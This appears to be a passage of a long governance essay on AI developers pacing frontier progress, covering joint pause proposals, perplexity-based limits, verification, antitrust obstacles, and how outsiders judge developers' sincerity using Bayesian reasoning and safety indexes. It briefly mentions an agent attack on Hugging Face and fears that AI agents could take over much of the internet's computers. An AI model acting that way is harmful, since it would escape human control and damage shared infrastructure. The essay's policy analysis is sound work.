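It also affects the competition argument. A developer that keeps racing because its rivals would be worse is trying to serve the common good based on its own estimate, as the scientists were. If even one such developer wrongly concludes that it has to race, its decision gives the others a better reason to race too. Before relying on the argument, a developer should at least find out whether informed people outside the company accept its estimate.

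The curse still supports part of the competition argument. If one of the five developers decided never to release the harmful product, the chance that someone would release it would fall only from 41 to 34 per cent. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the danger would remain, and only an arrangement among all five could remove it.

### Proposals to slow down together

By mid-2026 Anthropic was offering to take part in such an arrangement. Felstead describes an Anthropic Institute essay on *recursive self-improvement*, the prospect of an AI system designing its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree beforehand on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles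 disputes.

This is what a developer facing an assurance problem ought to say. The developer also risks little by saying it while nobody can verify a pause. The offer is more convincing if the company helps make verification possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went some way towards this in September. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers. An extra year or two for research on alignment, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

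1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

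Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf. ABC News warned in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting this into practice would be harder. Amodei's first step does not slow anything by itself, and METR's November finding suggests that Anthropic was still speeding up. That is consistent with his view that only a joint slowdown would work, but it also means that Anthropic had not yet slowed down for the sake of one.

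### What a limit would measure

A joint limit needs a measurable quantity. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using *perplexity* for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which here would be about 2.3. A model with a lower loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, tends to be more capable after the remaining stages.

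Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki suggested developers commit to shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although this would help competitors see where the company stood. Altman connected the proposed limits with the White House Accords, in which developers had agreed to establish safety standards.

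Perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. The improvement came from later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability but had roughly the same loss, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them the same.

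*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was Anthropic's reply in December. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it had drawbacks that a complete system would need to offset. Lorica picks out two of Anthropic's worries. Such a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which creates alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to invent better training methods, then leap ahead when the limit rose.

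Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into different pieces and test on different data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger system.

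Anthropic's earlier *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other measures, including how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These relate more closely to the danger that worries Amodei, but they depend heavily on a company's own records and definitions. A sensible limit would probably combine several measures, since a developer would find it harder to cheat on all of them.

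### Checking that the others have stopped

In the worked example, verification helps by lowering *q*, the chance that a rival takes the lead while the careful developer waits. But the facts that would reassure a rival are often the ones that would help it compete. For example, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

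Rivals would not need to see that evidence themselves if an evaluator they trusted saw it at every company and announced whether each was keeping to the limit. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this if they had equal access everywhere and companies could not edit the announcement. They would also need to interpret what they saw. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's with significant uncertainty. Checking whether a training run has stopped should be easier than judging how fast research is going, which is an argument for simple limits, even crude ones. This would not work in a country whose government kept the evaluators out.

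### Antitrust law

A joint pause may also be illegal in the United States, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead points out that a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

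The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A developer that pauses by itself faces little risk because it makes no agreement, while a formal pact between developers carries the most. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for defecting, would also prove an agreement in court.

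Safety might not be a valid defence under US antitrust law if rival developers agreed to hold back. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. A court might see catastrophic risks to outsiders differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

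This suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agreed to slow down could also save money, protect their prices and keep new competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead does not want a general exemption either. His earlier article in Lawfare suggests narrower remedies, such as new guidance from the antitrust agencies, or a protection for safety work like the existing one for sharing information about cyberattacks.

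The cleanest remedy would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and a careful developer would no longer have to guess what its rivals would do. In June, Felstead thought this was the least likely remedy in the near term. Six months later, the SAFE AI Act was still only a discussion draft, but it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

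## How outsiders can tell whether an organisation has these virtues

Until Congress passes such a statute, each developer has to guess which of its rivals would stop. Regulators, customers and job applicants also guess how careful a company is, and patients may wonder the same about a hospital. Most have little evidence beyond a few public acts and a lot of material the organisation wrote about itself.

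### Evidence of a disposition

One good act gives outsiders little evidence of how an organisation tends to behave. Repeated good acts are stronger evidence, but only if the circumstances vary. A developer that delays three releases in the months after a scandal has shown how it behaves after a scandal. A fourth delay two years later, when no journalist is paying attention, would be better evidence than the first three.

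Outsiders get even better evidence from how an organisation acts when doing the right thing becomes harder, so it matters whether the hospital would suspend its ranking program in a busy month like January as well as in a quiet one.

A kept promise is most useful as evidence of these virtues when keeping it has become inconvenient and when it was worded precisely enough for outsiders to notice a breach. An organisation deserves little credit for keeping a promise to "take safety seriously", because such a promise is almost impossible to break.

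Admitting an error is good evidence of these virtues if the organisation could have expected to get away with staying silent, which it couldn't if a newspaper was about to publish the story. Anthropic's disclosure about its missing biological weapons filters meets this test fairly well.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders learn about the models that a company announces it has withheld. They seldom learn that managers quietly shelved a model, or that the company released one it should have withheld, if the release caused no visible harm. They therefore can't work out how often the company holds back when it should. For example, if a company announces that it withheld two models in a year, outsiders can't tell whether those were the only dangerous ones or two of ten.

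A company's reasons are mostly hidden too, and nobody can observe how it would respond to a temptation it has not yet faced, such as a contract so large that the company's owner might overrule the release board. Even investigators with good access may be unable to share what persuaded them, as METR found at Anthropic.

People regularly judge one another's characters on evidence with gaps like these, and they are often right. But they should treat these judgements as probabilities and revise them as far as the evidence warrants.

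### What one withheld model is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of that revision. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer sincerely holds back when it should and that it only wants to look as if it does. Suppose also that a sincere developer would withhold a risky model 80 per cent of the time, since even sincere people misjudge risks or give way to pressure. If the developer then withholds such a model, how much the observer's opinion should change depends on how often an insincere developer would have done the same.

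If the delay costs little and brings good publicity, an insincere developer might withhold the model 70 per cent of the time. Of 100 sincere developers and 100 insincere ones, 80 and 70 respectively would withhold it, so the chance that a developer which withholds the model is sincere is 80 in 150:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 53 per cent

If the delay would hand large customers to a rival, an insincere developer might accept it only 10 per cent of the time. Then 80 of the 90 developers that withhold the model are sincere:

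(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89 per cent

The same method shows how far belief should fall if the developer releases the risky model instead.

| Cost of withholding | Sincere developers that withhold | Insincere developers that withhold | Belief in sincerity after withholding | Belief in sincerity after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
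| So high that sincere developers often give way | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Acts that require a large sacrifice from an organisation are therefore much better evidence than acts that require little. With these figures, sixteen delays that involved little sacrifice would provide as much evidence as one that involved a large sacrifice, but only if the sixteen were independent. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were not independent, because both followed the same run of incidents.

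An action is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would refuse to take it. A rich developer might happily spend $50 million on a safety institute that carries its name, because the publicity would be worth the money. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret, because an insincere developer might have done the same out of prudence. If the chance of that was 50 per cent, and the chance that a sincere developer would withhold the model was about 80 per cent, the decision should raise a 50 per cent belief in OpenAI's sincerity to about 62 per cent.

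These percentages are invented, and reasonable people will choose different ones, including different starting estimates. Someone who gave the developer only a 10 per cent chance of being sincere should move to 11 per cent after a delay that cost the company little, and to 47 per cent after a costly one. That person could reasonably still doubt a company that someone with a higher starting estimate now trusts. Both should apply their conclusions only to decisions of the same kind, because the developer may not show the same trait in others.

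### Asking the staff

Employees see much of what outsiders miss, and researchers have a questionnaire for them. Kaptein (2008), in *Developing and testing a measure for the ethical culture of organizations*, set out the Corporate Ethical Virtues scale, a list of 58 statements about a workplace. It covers eight conditions that he regards as virtues of the organisation:

1. Clarity: the organisation's ethical standards are concrete and easy to understand.
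2. Congruency of supervisors: immediate managers set a good example.
3. Congruency of senior management: so do the people at the top.
4. Feasibility: staff have the time and resources to act well.
5. Supportability: people trust one another and share a commitment to the organisation's values.
6. Transparency: people inside can see good and bad conduct and what comes of it.
7. Discussability: staff can raise ethical problems and talk about them.
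8. Sanctionability: managers reward good conduct and punish bad.

Kaptein began with 96 draft statements and discarded those that readers found unclear or that did not fit the rest. In the last of three rounds of testing, the answers of 725 employees fell into the eight groups he had predicted. *The shortened Corporate Ethical Virtues scale* (Huhtala, Kangas and colleagues, 2018) tested a version with 32 statements on 237 managers and 256 school psychologists in Finland. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum, a model with eight separate virtues scored 0.91 and a model with a single general trait scored 0.64. Kaptein was one of the team, so this was not a fully independent check.

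The eight virtues are not clearly distinct from one another. Among the managers, discussability and sanctionability had a correlation of 0.92, so a manager's score on one closely predicted their score on the other. Other researchers who studied the short scale in Lithuania found that answers fell into five groups instead of eight, though their method does not directly test the predicted eight-group structure.

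It matters more to outsiders whether high scores go with good conduct. Kaptein (2008), in *The Relationship between Ethical Culture and Unethical Behavior in Work Groups*, studied 301 sets of three people, each a manager and two direct subordinates. Six of the eight virtues were associated with less unethical behaviour in the group. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the virtues reduced the misconduct, because people who see colleagues cheating will probably rate their workplace lower.

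Survey results also depend on who answers. The Finnish managers gave higher ratings than the psychologists on seven of the eight virtues. On the example set by senior management, they averaged 4.60 out of 6, against the psychologists' 3.65. The two groups worked in different sectors and had different proportions of men and women, so rank may not be the explanation, but a company that surveyed mainly its managers could easily get a flattering result. An average can also hide differences between departments. According to Huhtala and colleagues, in an earlier survey of 2,146 people in one organisation, respondents' departments accounted for between 12 and 27 per cent of the variation in their answers. An AI company's average could therefore look respectable even if its security team was scrupulous and its research team reckless.

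Discussability is close to what made Riverside's nurses willing to phone the duty manager, so it bears on both moral courage and humility. Transparency and sanctionability concern only internal accountability. None of the eight virtues concerns restraint. The scale also does not assess an organisation's purpose, because Kaptein chose virtues that are "procedural and generic". Honest Tobacco could write clear rules against false expense claims, enforce them fairly, let everyone discuss them, and score well while it went on misleading smokers.

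An outsider needs a developer's permission to survey its staff. A developer that let an independent body run the survey each year and publish the results by department would be giving up some control, and its willingness to do so would itself be evidence of these virtues.

### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders can grade a company without its permission if they rely mainly on public material. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from companies' documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside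 experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the index's table lists as a C and its text as a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety. The previous edition covered eight companies, as Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Between the two editions, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F.

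The index is most useful on accountability, because it compares companies' policies with their records. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which outsiders could not have learned from the policy alone.

Some of the indicators concern humility, such as whether independent experts check a developer's tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it honestly revealed a weakness by saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

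The index captures moral courage and restraint much less well. The reviewers considered retaliation against staff who speak up, and complained that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. But no indicator measures what a company has withheld to its own disadvantage. A new indicator addresses military uses of AI, which is relevant to restraint, but the index barely covers a developer's decisions about ordinary uses.

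The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that concentrating on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture. The institute also has its own views, and campaigned for a pause in 2023. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A humble developer could reasonably decline to sign that statement. The evidence stops in early June, before the attack on Hugging Face and before most of the year's decisions to pause or withhold a model, so the grades leave out much of the best recent evidence about these companies' characters.

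### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind the model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and a group led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton collected the information on the other six.

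The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and what happened after people started using their models.

The researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, explains, and this may account for part of the fall. But some companies had also become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

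The index measures disclosure, which accountability requires because nobody can question a company about something it has kept secret. It doesn't measure whether anyone can demand an answer. A high score also doesn't show that transparency is part of a company's character. Byerly (2022), in *Group intellectual transparency*, argues that a group with this trait understands its own view well, communicates it skilfully, and does so because it wants other people to know and understand more. A company could publish a hundred facts to please corporate customers, and stop when they lost interest. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may care about where a model's data came from.

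The index covers humility only through companies' descriptions of their tests and risks, but the researchers found that most companies published too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. The index does not cover moral courage or restraint.

### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies in 2023 and a sixteenth in 2024 made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing by outsiders, protection of model weights and research on risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and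 the whole team discussed the rest.

The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, met 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

These figures are based on public evidence, which may not match what companies did. Companies got no credit for promises they had kept in private, although they had promised to publish proof under only one commitment, on public reporting. Conversely, many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

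The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. A company's record on the few commitments that cost money and win no customers would be better evidence of its character than its total score.

Some companies rank very differently on different measures. IBM, which came first for transparency in 2025, met 53 per cent of the White House indicators and scored zero on protecting model weights. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but was in the middle group for transparency. Both results may be right, since the two teams assessed different things in different years, but a single ranking is not enough to judge either company's character.

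Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that future commitments specify exactly what a company must do and what would prove it had done so, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Precise commitments would also be better evidence of character, because outsiders would know when a company had broken one.

### Ethics washing

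*Ethics washing* is using ethical language or gestures to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. It helps to delay laws. It also makes sincere companies harder to recognise, because a gesture that every company makes is not evidence of sincerity. For example, suppose 99 per cent of sincere companies and 97 per cent of insincere ones publish a statement of values. Someone who thought a company was 50 per cent likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to only about 50.5 per cent after reading its statement.

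A critic who accuses a company of ethics washing should show both that it sought credit and that its conduct stayed the same. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute applied the similar term "safety-washing" to companies that sell their products as safer than others when they barely differ on the largest risks. The institute also reported that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring about safety than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. Such a mismatch is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a company can honestly believe that a particular safety bill is bad.

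Suspicion can also go too far. Someone who calls every release reckless and every delay a marketing trick will give a company no credit whatever it does. If everyone judged this way, companies would have less reason to behave well, since their reputation would be the same either way. Even an insincere promise can be useful, because employees and journalists can quote it when the company breaks it. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the institute's findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. People could see this retreat only because the companies had published their original pledges.

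### What silence means

Both indexes and the White House study rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that says little generally scores badly. This often seems fair under Bayes' rule. Suppose that 90 per cent of careful companies would publish their safety tests but only half of careless ones would. If a company doesn't publish its tests, someone who thought it equally likely to be careful or careless should lower their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50 to 17 per cent.

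Silence is weaker evidence of carelessness when careful companies also have grounds for secrecy. A company that described exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves. If 60 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones keep quiet about this, silence should lower the belief that a company is careful only from 50 to 43 per cent. The eleven zeros for weight security are therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. The Future of Life Institute faced a similar difficulty in grading DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance, where all three got an F. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others observed that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies either.

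Disclosure can also make the better company look worse. Suppose one developer has ten security incidents in a year and reports them all, while another has twenty and reports two. Anyone who counts published incidents will prefer the second developer. The error reports from Edmondson's hospital teams could mislead people in the same way. To avoid this mistake, outsiders need a second source, such as an auditor, a regulator or the companies affected by the incidents. If a company reported nearly everything the other source found, it deserves credit for candour even when the total is alarming.

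### When a score becomes a target

The indexes' publishers want companies to respond to their scores. The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". But a company can often raise its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Wan and colleagues found signs that companies manage their scores. Companies that prepared their own reports and spent longer discussing them with the researchers scored considerably higher. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large developers like these want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have no reason to aim for a high one.

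When companies act to raise their score on an index, the risk of being misled depends on what the index measures. Companies published new information in 2024 to improve their transparency scores, and the public got that information whatever the motive. A score is more likely to mislead when it measures a stand-in for what people care about. For example, a company can write an excellent whistleblowing policy in a week to improve its grade, but its staff may be as afraid to report problems as before.

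Changing the indicators makes it harder for companies to prepare for them, but it also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, as is now the case with the Stanford index. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, which makes trends clearer but also makes it easier for companies to prepare. A sensible compromise would be to keep a fixed core and add a few surprise checks each year, such as interviews with people who have recently left the company. It would also help to give more weight to what a company has done than to its policies, because policies are easier to change than a record.

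### Questions an outsider could ask

None of these instruments covers all four virtues. The questions below draw on the cases and arguments in earlier sections. Nobody has tested them as a scale, and they would be a poor basis for ranking organisations.

| Virtue | Question | An answer that should count for little |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Which deployment decision did internal doubts change in the past year? | "We tell users that AI can make mistakes" |
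| Epistemic humility | Before the launch, what result did the organisation say would make it stop? | "We learn from every release" |
| Accountability | Who chose the investigators' questions, and who could edit their findings? | "We welcomed an outside review" |
| Accountability | Which faults did it report that nobody else was about to expose? | An apology after the newspaper story |
| Moral courage | What did it withhold while a rival was selling something similar, and what did that cost? | A delay to a product that was not ready |
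| Moral courage | What happened to the last few people who objected to a launch? | A copy of the policy on speaking up |
| Restraint | Which lawful and profitable uses has it turned down, and does it still refuse them? | A ban on something no customer wanted |
| Restraint | When did it last cut back a use of AI before anyone ordered it to? | Compliance with a regulator's order |

Most of the questions are about a particular event, because events leave evidence that others can check. A former employee can confirm or deny that an objection changed a launch date, but nobody can check a general claim that the company "values dissent". A small organisation may have no event to report under some headings, and that alone shouldn't count against it.

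Patients could ask a hospital several of these questions, such as how many times nurses suspended the ranking program last winter, how quickly a manager replied, and whether those nurses still work there. If the hospital reports that nobody suspended it in January, the program may be very good, or the nurses may have stopped checking its rankings. The patients could then ask how many of the errors planted in the last training exercise the nurses caught.
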